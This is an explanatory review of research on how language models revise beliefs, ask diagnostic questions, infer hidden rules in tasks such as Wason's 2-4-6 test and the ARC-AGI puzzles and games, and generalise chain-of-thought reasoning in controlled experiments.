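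Models that revise well can still answer too soon. More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, although the models were told to wait. Laboratory results seemed to prompt first answers. When the results arrived on the second of ten turns, GPT-5-mini first answered on that turn in 75.0% of cases, compared with 13.9% when they arrived halfway through. Part of that difference arises because the model had often already answered by halfway. Early answers do the most harm when someone acts on them before the rest of the evidence comes in.

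Outside medicine, models can make the opposite mistake. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five LLMs choose batches of experiments, such as which protein variants to test next. With reasoning switched on, an LLM judge estimated each model's beliefs from its chain of thought. The analysis rests on the fact that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expected to become less confident, it would lower its confidence now. Akke and colleagues therefore measured how far a belief p at one step predicts the change at the next:

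$$p_{t+1} - p_t = a + M\,p_t + \varepsilon_t$$

For a rational reasoner, the slope M is zero. A positive slope means beliefs become entrenched, and a negative slope means new results displace old beliefs too readily. M was negative for every model after correction for measurement noise, which by itself pushes the slope below zero. The models overreacted to new data, most of all to the first batch.

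Although the models readily revised their explanations, they searched too narrowly for evidence. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their chains of thought, but mostly chose candidates close to ones they had already tried. Removing the record of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration.

### What distinguishes a failed chain of thought?

Salimi and colleagues also looked for signs of failure in the models' written chains of reasoning. These chains come from the tasks that gave the model all the evidence at the start, because the multi-turn episodes did not ask for a written chain. An LLM judge split each chain into steps and marked features such as changes of direction and unresolved contradictions.

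Unresolved contradictions were more common in failed chains from the first steps, before the model had settled on an answer. In one mystery about a stolen book, GPT-5.6-Luna began by accusing a boy called Rusty because the thief's note was in a chapter he cared about. It then read his sadness and the book's return as further signs of guilt. The right answer was Uncle Ezra, the only person who controlled the book's hiding place.

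Committing to an answer early did not by itself predict failure. On another mystery, GPT-5.6-Luna named the right culprit in its first sentence in one attempt and in its last sentence in another. In the three models that Salimi and colleagues compared most closely, chains of reasoning first mentioned their eventual answer halfway through on average, whether that answer was right or wrong. Chains that reached the right answer used more of the evidence, 72% of the observations compared with 61% for those that reached a wrong one.

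Backtracking, where a model notices an error in its own reasoning and changes direction, was more common around the middle of wrong chains. As with long chains, this may only reflect harder questions, and a model that has already gone wrong has more to correct. Still, visible backtracking does not guarantee that the final answer is right.

### Do models ask useful questions?

The five interactive datasets in AbductionBench let the model decide what to ask or test. The best score was 58% on VivaBench, which simulates an oral medical examination, and 44% on Med-Inquire, another test of diagnosis. On Cloud-OpsBench, the model must find a fault in a cloud computing system and name both the type of fault and the faulty component to get credit. The best score was 10%, and four of the eight models scored zero.

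An LLM judge that was given the right answer also marked whether each question or test was relevant to it. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the relevant share fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured. For GPT-5.6-Luna, it fell from 37% to 18%. The later figures come only from episodes that lasted that long, which tend to be the harder ones, so the drop does not by itself show that models get worse at choosing relevant questions and tests as an investigation goes on.

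Suppose half of the cases are easy, with 50% of questions relevant, and half are hard, with 20% relevant. The average starts at 35% and falls to 20% once the easy cases have finished, even though the questioning has not got worse in either group. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge this effect but do not measure its size, which could be done by comparing early and late questions within the same episodes. The marking may also be too harsh, since a question that rules out a plausible rival explanation can look irrelevant to someone who already knows the answer.

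Episodes that opened with a relevant question ended with a right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. Here too, easy cases may make both a good first question and a right answer more likely. To find out whether better questions lead to better diagnoses, researchers have to change the questions and keep the model the same.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing that. It turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, and had up to 50 turns to question the patient or order tests. A second model played the patient from a script, and test results came only from the original report. Each model also diagnosed the same cases with all the evidence supplied, and again from the consultations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash,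 the most accurate questioner, with the diagnosis removed. The table shows the percentage of diagnoses that were right or partly right.

| Model | Built-in reasoning | Whole case supplied | Own consultation | GLM's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Yes | 79.7 | 54.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Yes | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
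| Llama 4 Scout | No | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | No | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

Every model lost between 24.8 and 36.5 points when it had to gather the evidence itself. Built-in reasoning did not prevent this, since models with it had both the two smallest losses and the two largest. Spreading the evidence over several turns is probably not the main cause, because when Fang and colleagues did this and held the question back until the end, their models scored only about four points lower than when they were given the whole case at once.

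GLM's consultations helped every other model. The three weakest recovered about two thirds of what they had lost, which is good evidence that poor questioning was hurting their performance. GPT-6 Luna recovered only a quarter of its loss, so even the best questioner missed much of the useful evidence.

The exchange did not completely isolate the effect of questioning, because the consultations included GLM's written readings of scans and other images, which gave weaker models some of its interpretation too. The supplied cases also sometimes contained a test result, such as a biopsy, that nearly revealed the diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues counted an answer as a success even if it named only the right category of disease. Under the strict standard, GLM's success rate falls from 54.4% to 36.6%.

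Asking more questions did not ensure accuracy. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by about 22 points. However, GLM ordered many more tests than any other model, so thoroughness may have contributed to its lead. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), some models asked many questions and still took a poor history. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked few and may have lost marks by settling on a diagnosis too soon.

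Poor questioning is only one cause of failed consultations. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) analysed 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all older models. In 30% of them, the model failed mainly because it never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with suspected heart failure gets breathless when lying down.

One response is to have an LLM argue against the leading diagnosis. MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built from several LLM roles, includes a "Dr. Challenger" role that looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.

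### Are people better at changing their minds?

Doctors can also settle on a diagnosis too early. *CLIMB* (2026) cites a 2005 study of diagnostic errors in internal medicine in which the most common cognitive fault was premature closure, meaning that doctors stopped considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis. The order of evidence affects people too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises classic experiments by Hogarth and Einhorn in which people sometimes gave too much weight to early evidence and sometimes to late evidence.

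Direct comparisons between models and people are few and narrow. A study cited in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) found more diagnostic anchoring in LLMs than in physicians, but it used written cases with fixed options, which are very different from a consultation. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), an experiment on gender stereotypes about jobs such as pilot found that question order shifted two models' probability estimates but not people's.

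Neither AbductionBench nor Hx2Dx had doctors or engineers investigate the same cases, so their scores cannot show whether models are worse than people at this work. A human baseline would also need marking that accepts a range of answers, because experts can disagree. Physicians in *ER-Reason* (2025) rated on a five-point scale how far each new finding should shift a diagnosis, and they gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

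## Can models work out unfamiliar rules from examples or by experiment?

Someone who finds a machine with no manual has to infer its rules, either from examples of what it does or by experimenting with it. This is induction. It differs from diagnosis, where a doctor can usually choose among diseases that medicine already knows. In the pooled results, models that do not reason at length before answering had a median score of 28.8% on induction. A 2025 experiment found that reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models.

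### Does reasoning help models infer a rule?

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) hid new rules in chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack. They gave eight models short records of play and asked them to state the rules. Each chess game had eight pieces. Four moved in ordinary ways, such as one square in any direction, and four followed special rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

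Most models scored above 90% on the ordinary rules. On one of the special chess rules, the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, and the reasoning models less than 25%. The reasoning models also did worse on the special rules in the other three games.

To explain this, Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a series of steps. Each step poses a smaller question, answers it and adjusts the current belief about the final answer. The error after step k is:

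$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

Here γ is the size of the adjustment, α is the relevance of the smaller question (from −1 to 1), and ε is random error in answering it. Ignoring ε, a step with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.8 cuts the existing error by 40%. With the same γ, a misleading question with α = −0.4 increases the error by 20%.

Jin and colleagues conclude that there is an ideal number of steps, after which more reasoning makes the answer worse. The equation alone does not imply this. If the questions are equally good throughout and the adjustments stay the same size, an average error that has been falling will level off. It will rise again only if something gets worse along the way, such as the relevance of the questions.

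The experiment also did not isolate the effect of reasoning. Three of the four reasoning models were small: QwQ-32B, Grok-3-Mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, OpenAI's o3, was not small, so size probably doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-4o marked the answers, including its own, and accepted only the intended rule, although a few moves can fit several rules.

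A fairer test compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failing to Falsify*, using three Qwen3 models and a different rule-finding task. Reasoning raised the success rate from 6% to 21% for the smallest model, from 23% to 34% for the middle one and from 33% to 41% for the largest, so it does not hurt induction in general.

### Do models try to prove themselves wrong?

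Jhaveri and colleagues used a version of an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many people guessed a rule like "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with triples such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the real rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Only a triple that broke the rule they had guessed, such as 1, 2, 3, could show them that their guess was too narrow.

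Of Wason's 29 participants, six gave the right rule on their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right first time had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it. For those whose first answer was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

In the version for LLMs, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple, learns whether it fits and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds. Each model played 80 games, with rules such as "all odd" or "all prime numbers", and succeeded if any of its guesses was right. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two kinds of advice that psychologists had developed for people. For "Think in Opposites", they told the model to take one property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. For "Dual-Goal", they asked it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for all the rest. The table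 shows the percentage of games that five of the eleven set-ups solved.

| Model | Reasoning | No advice | Think in Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Yes | 73 | 78 | 78 |

The average success rate of the six set-ups with reasoning rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over both kinds of advice. The five without reasoning gained less from Think in Opposites, and with Dual-Goal their average fell from about 19% to 13%. Keeping track of two rules may be too difficult for a model that can't reason before it answers.

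Because only the instructions changed, this is good evidence that poor choice of tests was limiting the reasoning models' performance. However, reasoning did not itself make models more likely to test against their guesses. When Jhaveri and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, the ratio of contradicting to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The model nevertheless solved more games, probably because it drew better conclusions from the results it had.

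Models may have read about the 2-4-6 task in training, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words. A model might see "pocketed bat, skimmer, tarsius glis" and have to work out that the rule is "animals". If it guesses "vertebrates" and proposes three more vertebrates, the answer will always be yes. The model has to try something like insects to find that the rule is broader.

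Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate, 75%, and the best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 41%. Small reasoning models did badly, with GPT-5-Nano at 12%. GPT-5.2-Chat expected only 27% of its tests to fit its guess at the rule, compared with 66–82% for the models without reasoning. Across all 12 models, those that relied more on confirming tests succeeded less often.

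A test that fits the guess can still refute it when the real rule is narrower. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess, and the answer "no" refutes it. Both benchmarks mostly use rules that are broader than the obvious guess, so a player could do well just by guessing broader rules than the examples suggest.

### The ARC grid puzzles

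The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known tests of induction in AI. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first one in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here is a very easy puzzle of this kind, with letters for colours and dots for empty squares:

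```
Example 1          Example 2          Test

B . .     . . B    . R .     . R .    G . .
B . .  →  . . B    R . .  →  . . R    . G Y  →  ?
. . .     . . .    . . .     . . .    Y . .
```

After the first example, the rule could be "move every coloured square to the right-hand edge" or "reflect the grid from left to right". The second example rules out the first idea, because the red square in the middle column stays where it is. Reflecting the test grid gives G in the top right corner, Y and G in the first two squares of the middle row, and Y in the bottom right corner. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours, and their rules are much less familiar.

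*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, also describes the earlier ones. In the first open competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best score was 53.5%, from systems that trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, ten times as long as those in ARC-AGI-1.

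OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. ARC Prize reported that the winner of its competition later that year reached 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. That score is not directly comparable with those of the OpenAI models, because the winning entry ran a small model on puzzles that outside companies never see. In July 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the LLMs that still fail ARC-AGI-2 are old or weak models.

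The meaning of the high scores is less clear. The foundation believes leading models were trained on large amounts of ARC-like material, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle with numbers in place of colours. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model's chain of thought correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta.

This shows that the training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising for puzzles that have been public since 2019, but not that the model had seen the private puzzles. The semi-private puzzles, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, do carry what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls "some risk of leakage", because they pass through the companies' systems.

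The foundation worries more that a developer could get round the secrecy of the private puzzles without any leak. A model can invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, most of the private ones would resemble something in training.

### What does ARC-AGI-3 ask a model to do?

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games that come with no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a square or undo a move. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one game, FT09, in which the player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

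The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and later levels combine what the player should have learned on earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games, uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

A model gets no credit for a level unless it completes it, and then its score depends on how many actions it used:

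$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

Here a is the number of actions the model used and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. If people need 10 actions and the model uses 20, it scores 25%. If it uses 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so a model that completes only the first three can score at most 40%.

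The scoring rules changed soon after the release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of ten players. The leading models could hardly play under either version of the rules. The Decoder reported 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the revised paper lists 0.50%, the highest of the launch scores.

The foundation often states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

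### How did GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fail?

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of their games and the text of their reasoning. For each game, it wrote down a correct strategy, used AI coding tools to compare the model's reasoning with that strategy, and had a person check the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

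The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what the action was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth step that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored zero.

The models' training also directly hindered them, because they mistook unfamiliar games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout. In other cases, models mistook the game for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted moves on objects that would have mattered in those games.

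A model could complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake did no harm there, but the second level required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing. Opus 4.7 decided instead that it should click each target to fill it, and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often came up with the right idea and then failed to commit to it. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirrored movement that explains the game but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is weaker because its reasoning was not visible in the scored runs, so the foundation had to use separate runs in which it prompted the model to explain itself.

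### How much of the failure was forgetting?

GPT-5.5 may have kept reopening settled questions simply because it no longer had its earlier reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and context, threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and brief notes about them, but the harness began deleting the oldest parts of this record once it passed 175,000 characters.

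OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue without losing the beginning. With these settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores suggest, but the foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September confirmed that memory makes a large difference.

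Forgetting does not explain all the failures in the replays. In ka59, Opus 4.7 failed because it kept relying on a wrong idea from the first level, and a better memory might have preserved that idea too.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but only the notes the model chooses to write carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had recommended. The table shows the percentage scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

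| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The well-known 99.9% is the best of six nearly identical results. Many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the site's earlier coverage on this point and gave the like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%. Between those two results, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

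With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

### Memory or inference?

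Both columns of the table show the same model, so a difference in basic ability to infer rules cannot explain the gap between them. Astra could finish some games only when it had access to its earlier work, not just its notes. At low effort, changing the harness raised its score by 80 points.

But memory does not explain the whole improvement since July. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder games with similar help, and it beat Sol by 55 points on the Standard harness. Inference, planning or familiarity with games of this type had therefore improved as well.

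Memory and inference are hard to separate completely, because a player must already have some idea of what matters in the game to write a useful note. Astra was good at writing such notes and invented a compact notation for them. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. On the Standard harness, the score depends partly on the quality of these notes, so a low score could reflect poor understanding, poor note-taking or both.

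In the bottom row of the table, the Provider Adapter raised the score of a model set to do no reasoning from 35.2% to 96.7%. Such a model should have little hidden reasoning to keep, which suggests that much of the gain came from keeping and summarising the conversation. Results with only one of the two features switched on would settle this, but ARC Prize has not published any.

Two papers from October 2026 show another way to remember, by writing a game's rules as a program. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an early system that kept its memory in ordinary prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. Its successor wrote programs that simulate the game. A program has the advantage that the model can run it against the record of past moves, and any mismatch shows that the supposed rule is wrong. Models in the 2-4-6 task often neglected to make this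 kind of test.

*Memento 3* (2026) uses a similar method. The system observes the game, revises a written rulebook, turns it into a program and checks the program's predictions, while the LLM stays unchanged. It completed every level of all 25 public games, using 44% as many actions as people did. Astra did much the same when another harness let it run code. For tu93, a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added others for fighting and for predicting patrols.

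These results show what a model and its tools can do together. They are weaker evidence of performance on new games, because the public games have been available since March and anyone designing a harness can study them. ARC Prize demonstrated the problem with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also found that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. One of the first prizewinners in its 2026 competition, ARC Prize reports, found the public games a poor guide to scores on the hidden ones.

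### What do the games show about other unfamiliar problems?

On the optimistic reading, the gap between people and models was largely one of memory, and it has closed for games like these. Astra earned its near-perfect score on semi-private games, which the foundation designed to differ from the public ones. It also needed fewer moves than people, so it did not rely on brute force. The scores below 1% from spring 2026 therefore no longer represent the limit of what LLMs can do.

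The comparison with people favours the machine in some ways. The human testers had no scratchpad, and the score does not penalise long or expensive thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted. Such costs tend to fall, so the expense is a weak objection to the claim that a model can do the task at all.

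A stronger objection is that the games are, as ARC Prize points out, deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal that the software detects. A laboratory experimenter, by contrast, gets noisy results, may be measuring the wrong thing and receives no signal that the problem is solved. ARC Prize accepts that Astra met the standard it had set and calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

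The optimistic reading is therefore well supported for small, predictable worlds where a player can experiment freely. The scores don't show that the same model would find the rules of a messy world. The biochemical experiments give some reason to doubt it, because models in them searched too close to what they had already tried, although those were different models.

Even the narrower claim depends on what Astra was trained on. OpenAI has been able to study the public games, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones, as with the grid puzzles. The foundation tries to test only systems that nobody has specially prepared for its games, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

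There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on such games, and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months is consistent with either a general improvement or training on similar games. Testing Astra on new games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 in both format and rules would help distinguish these explanations. Its score should drop much more if it has mainly learned to play ARC-style games than if it has learned how to explore unfamiliar systems.

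## What do models trained under controlled conditions show about going beyond their training data?

Researchers who train a small model from scratch on data they generate themselves know what it was trained on, which is uncertain for GPT-6 Astra and other commercial models. They can then change one feature of the test, such as the length of the problems, and measure how much the model's performance drops.

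### Is chain of thought a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on puzzles made of short strings of letters. The smallest had 62,000 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the largest 3 billion. The main puzzles use two operations, called "swap" and "move" here:

- Swap replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, returning to A after Z. A becomes N, and N becomes A.
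- Move takes the first letter of the string and puts it at the end.

Each problem consists of a string and two operations. The model writes the result of the first operation as its chain of thought, then the final answer. If the string is APPL and the operations are swap and then move, the model should write NCCY and then CCYN.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned (further trained) two existing models on these puzzles. The table shows how often, in per cent, both the steps and the answer were exactly right. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

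| Test problems | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New pair of familiar operations | 0.01 | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| Pair with one unfamiliar operation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters N–Z after training on A–M | 0 | – | – |
| Three or five letters after training on four | 0 | – | – |
| One operation after training on two | – | 0 | 0 |
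| Three operations after training on two | – | 0 | 0.26 |
| Familiar problems with 5% of the input disturbed | – | 32.30 | 9.96 |

In one problem from the test on new letters, a model trained on A to M had to apply move and then swap to NNNQ. The correct chain is NNQN, then AADA, but the model wrote AACE, then NNPR. The first step is wrong and contains none of the letters in the question, only letters from A to M, as that step did in training. The second step is a correct swap of AACE.

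This test is harder than it looks. To a model trained from scratch, letters are arbitrary symbols with no alphabetical order. If all the training problems use move and then swap, they show that A becomes N but never what N becomes, so no solver could learn the second step from them. The failure on move is more informative because move works the same way on every letter.

The models also gave answers of the length they were trained on. Given the five letters IGLLQ, a model trained on four-letter strings answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. The disturbed-input tests inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question. Some of the loss in performance on these tests may be unavoidable, since replacing a letter with a meaningless symbol removes information.

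The most important failure is on new pairs of operations, because the model had practised both operations in other pairs. It trained on swap–swap, swap–move and move–swap, and was tested on move–move. It always wrote the first step correctly, but only 0.01% of its final answers were right. Even those seem to be accidents, because swap and move give the same result for some strings, such as ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which is enough to explain the score.

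The reverse also happened when models trained only on swap–move were tested on move–swap. They wrote the wrong steps every time but still gave the right answer every time, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues used a pair whose order does matter, the models no longer gave the right answers. The mismatches between chain of thought and answer were systematic here, unlike the single cases in the murder mysteries.

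Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and is not logical inference. Their training data allow a narrower explanation, because in every training problem that begins with move, the second operation is swap. A model that ignored the second instruction whenever the first was move would make no mistakes in training, and would then fail the move–move test in just this way. The models didn't learn that the two instructions are independent, but little in the training data showed that they were.

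Zhao and colleagues support their view with a bound on the model's average loss (a measure of error) on the test problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. No move–move problem appears in training, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. Because the loss can never exceed B, the bound allows any result, including total failure, and does not predict which will occur.

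### When can models recombine familiar steps?

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) are more hopeful. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, they argue that a model can solve a long problem it has never seen by applying familiar single steps one after another. Similarly, someone who can translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by going through French.

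Their central result limits the loss on the whole task by the losses on its steps:

$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

T is the number of steps, k is the number of tokens the model writes at each step, R_i is the average loss on step i, and B is again the largest possible loss. The proof has three parts:

1. The model writes whichever token it considers most probable. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss on it is at least log 2. Averaged over the k tokens, a wrong step has a loss of at least (log 2)/k.
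2. The chance of an error at step i is therefore at most R_i × k/log 2.
3. The chance that any step fails is at most the sum of these chances, and a failed chain costs at most B.

A further term accounts for the limited training data. For a chain of T steps with n examples of each step, this term grows in proportion to √(T/n), so a chain four times as long only doubles it. This relies on one model handling all the steps and on limits to that model's complexity. The sum of the step losses can still grow in direct proportion to T.

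The bound depends heavily on its assumptions. Training must cover each kind of step in the situations where the long task will require it. If the situations differ, the bound includes a penalty for each step. The model's output so far must also contain everything it needs for the next step. The analysis does not cover reinforcement learning or search.

The bound is more useful for describing how errors build up than for predicting a score. For nine steps of ten tokens each, with an average loss of 0.01 per step, its right-hand side is 1.3B, which exceeds the maximum possible loss.

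To test the theory, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates, applied to strings of six symbols. The table shows the percentage of right answers on problems of different lengths.

| Training problems | Chain of thought | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
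| Three steps | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| One step | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

A model trained only on three-step problems solved 79.3% of nine-step ones with a chain of thought and 5.1% without it. In another test, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from all the multi-step training problems but kept it in the single-step ones. Accuracy on nine-step problems still ranged from 66.7% to 87.1%, depending on which operation was removed. This is good evidence that models can recombine familiar steps.

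Longer problems remained difficult, and accumulating errors don't fully explain why. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step problems. If each step were as reliable in longer problems, it would solve about 77% (0.918³) of nine-step problems, but it solved only 22.3%. Each step must have become less reliable in longer problems, perhaps because a nine-step problem begins with a longer list of operations than any in the model's training data.

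Keeping a written record also helped. In the standard format, the model restates the current string and the remaining operations at every step. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems, but only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems.

### Why do the two sets of experiments disagree?

Both groups would expect a model to struggle with an unfamiliar step, such as when it has trained on A to M and is given N to Z. They disagree about new combinations of familiar steps, which models handled successfully in one set of experiments and almost always failed in the other.

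Prior training explains part of the difference, since Qwen3-4B was already a capable model and had probably seen strings reversed before. But it cannot explain all of it, because Qwen3-14B failed the other test. The written record cannot fully explain the difference either, because the chains in the "mirage" experiments also show the current string and the remaining operation.

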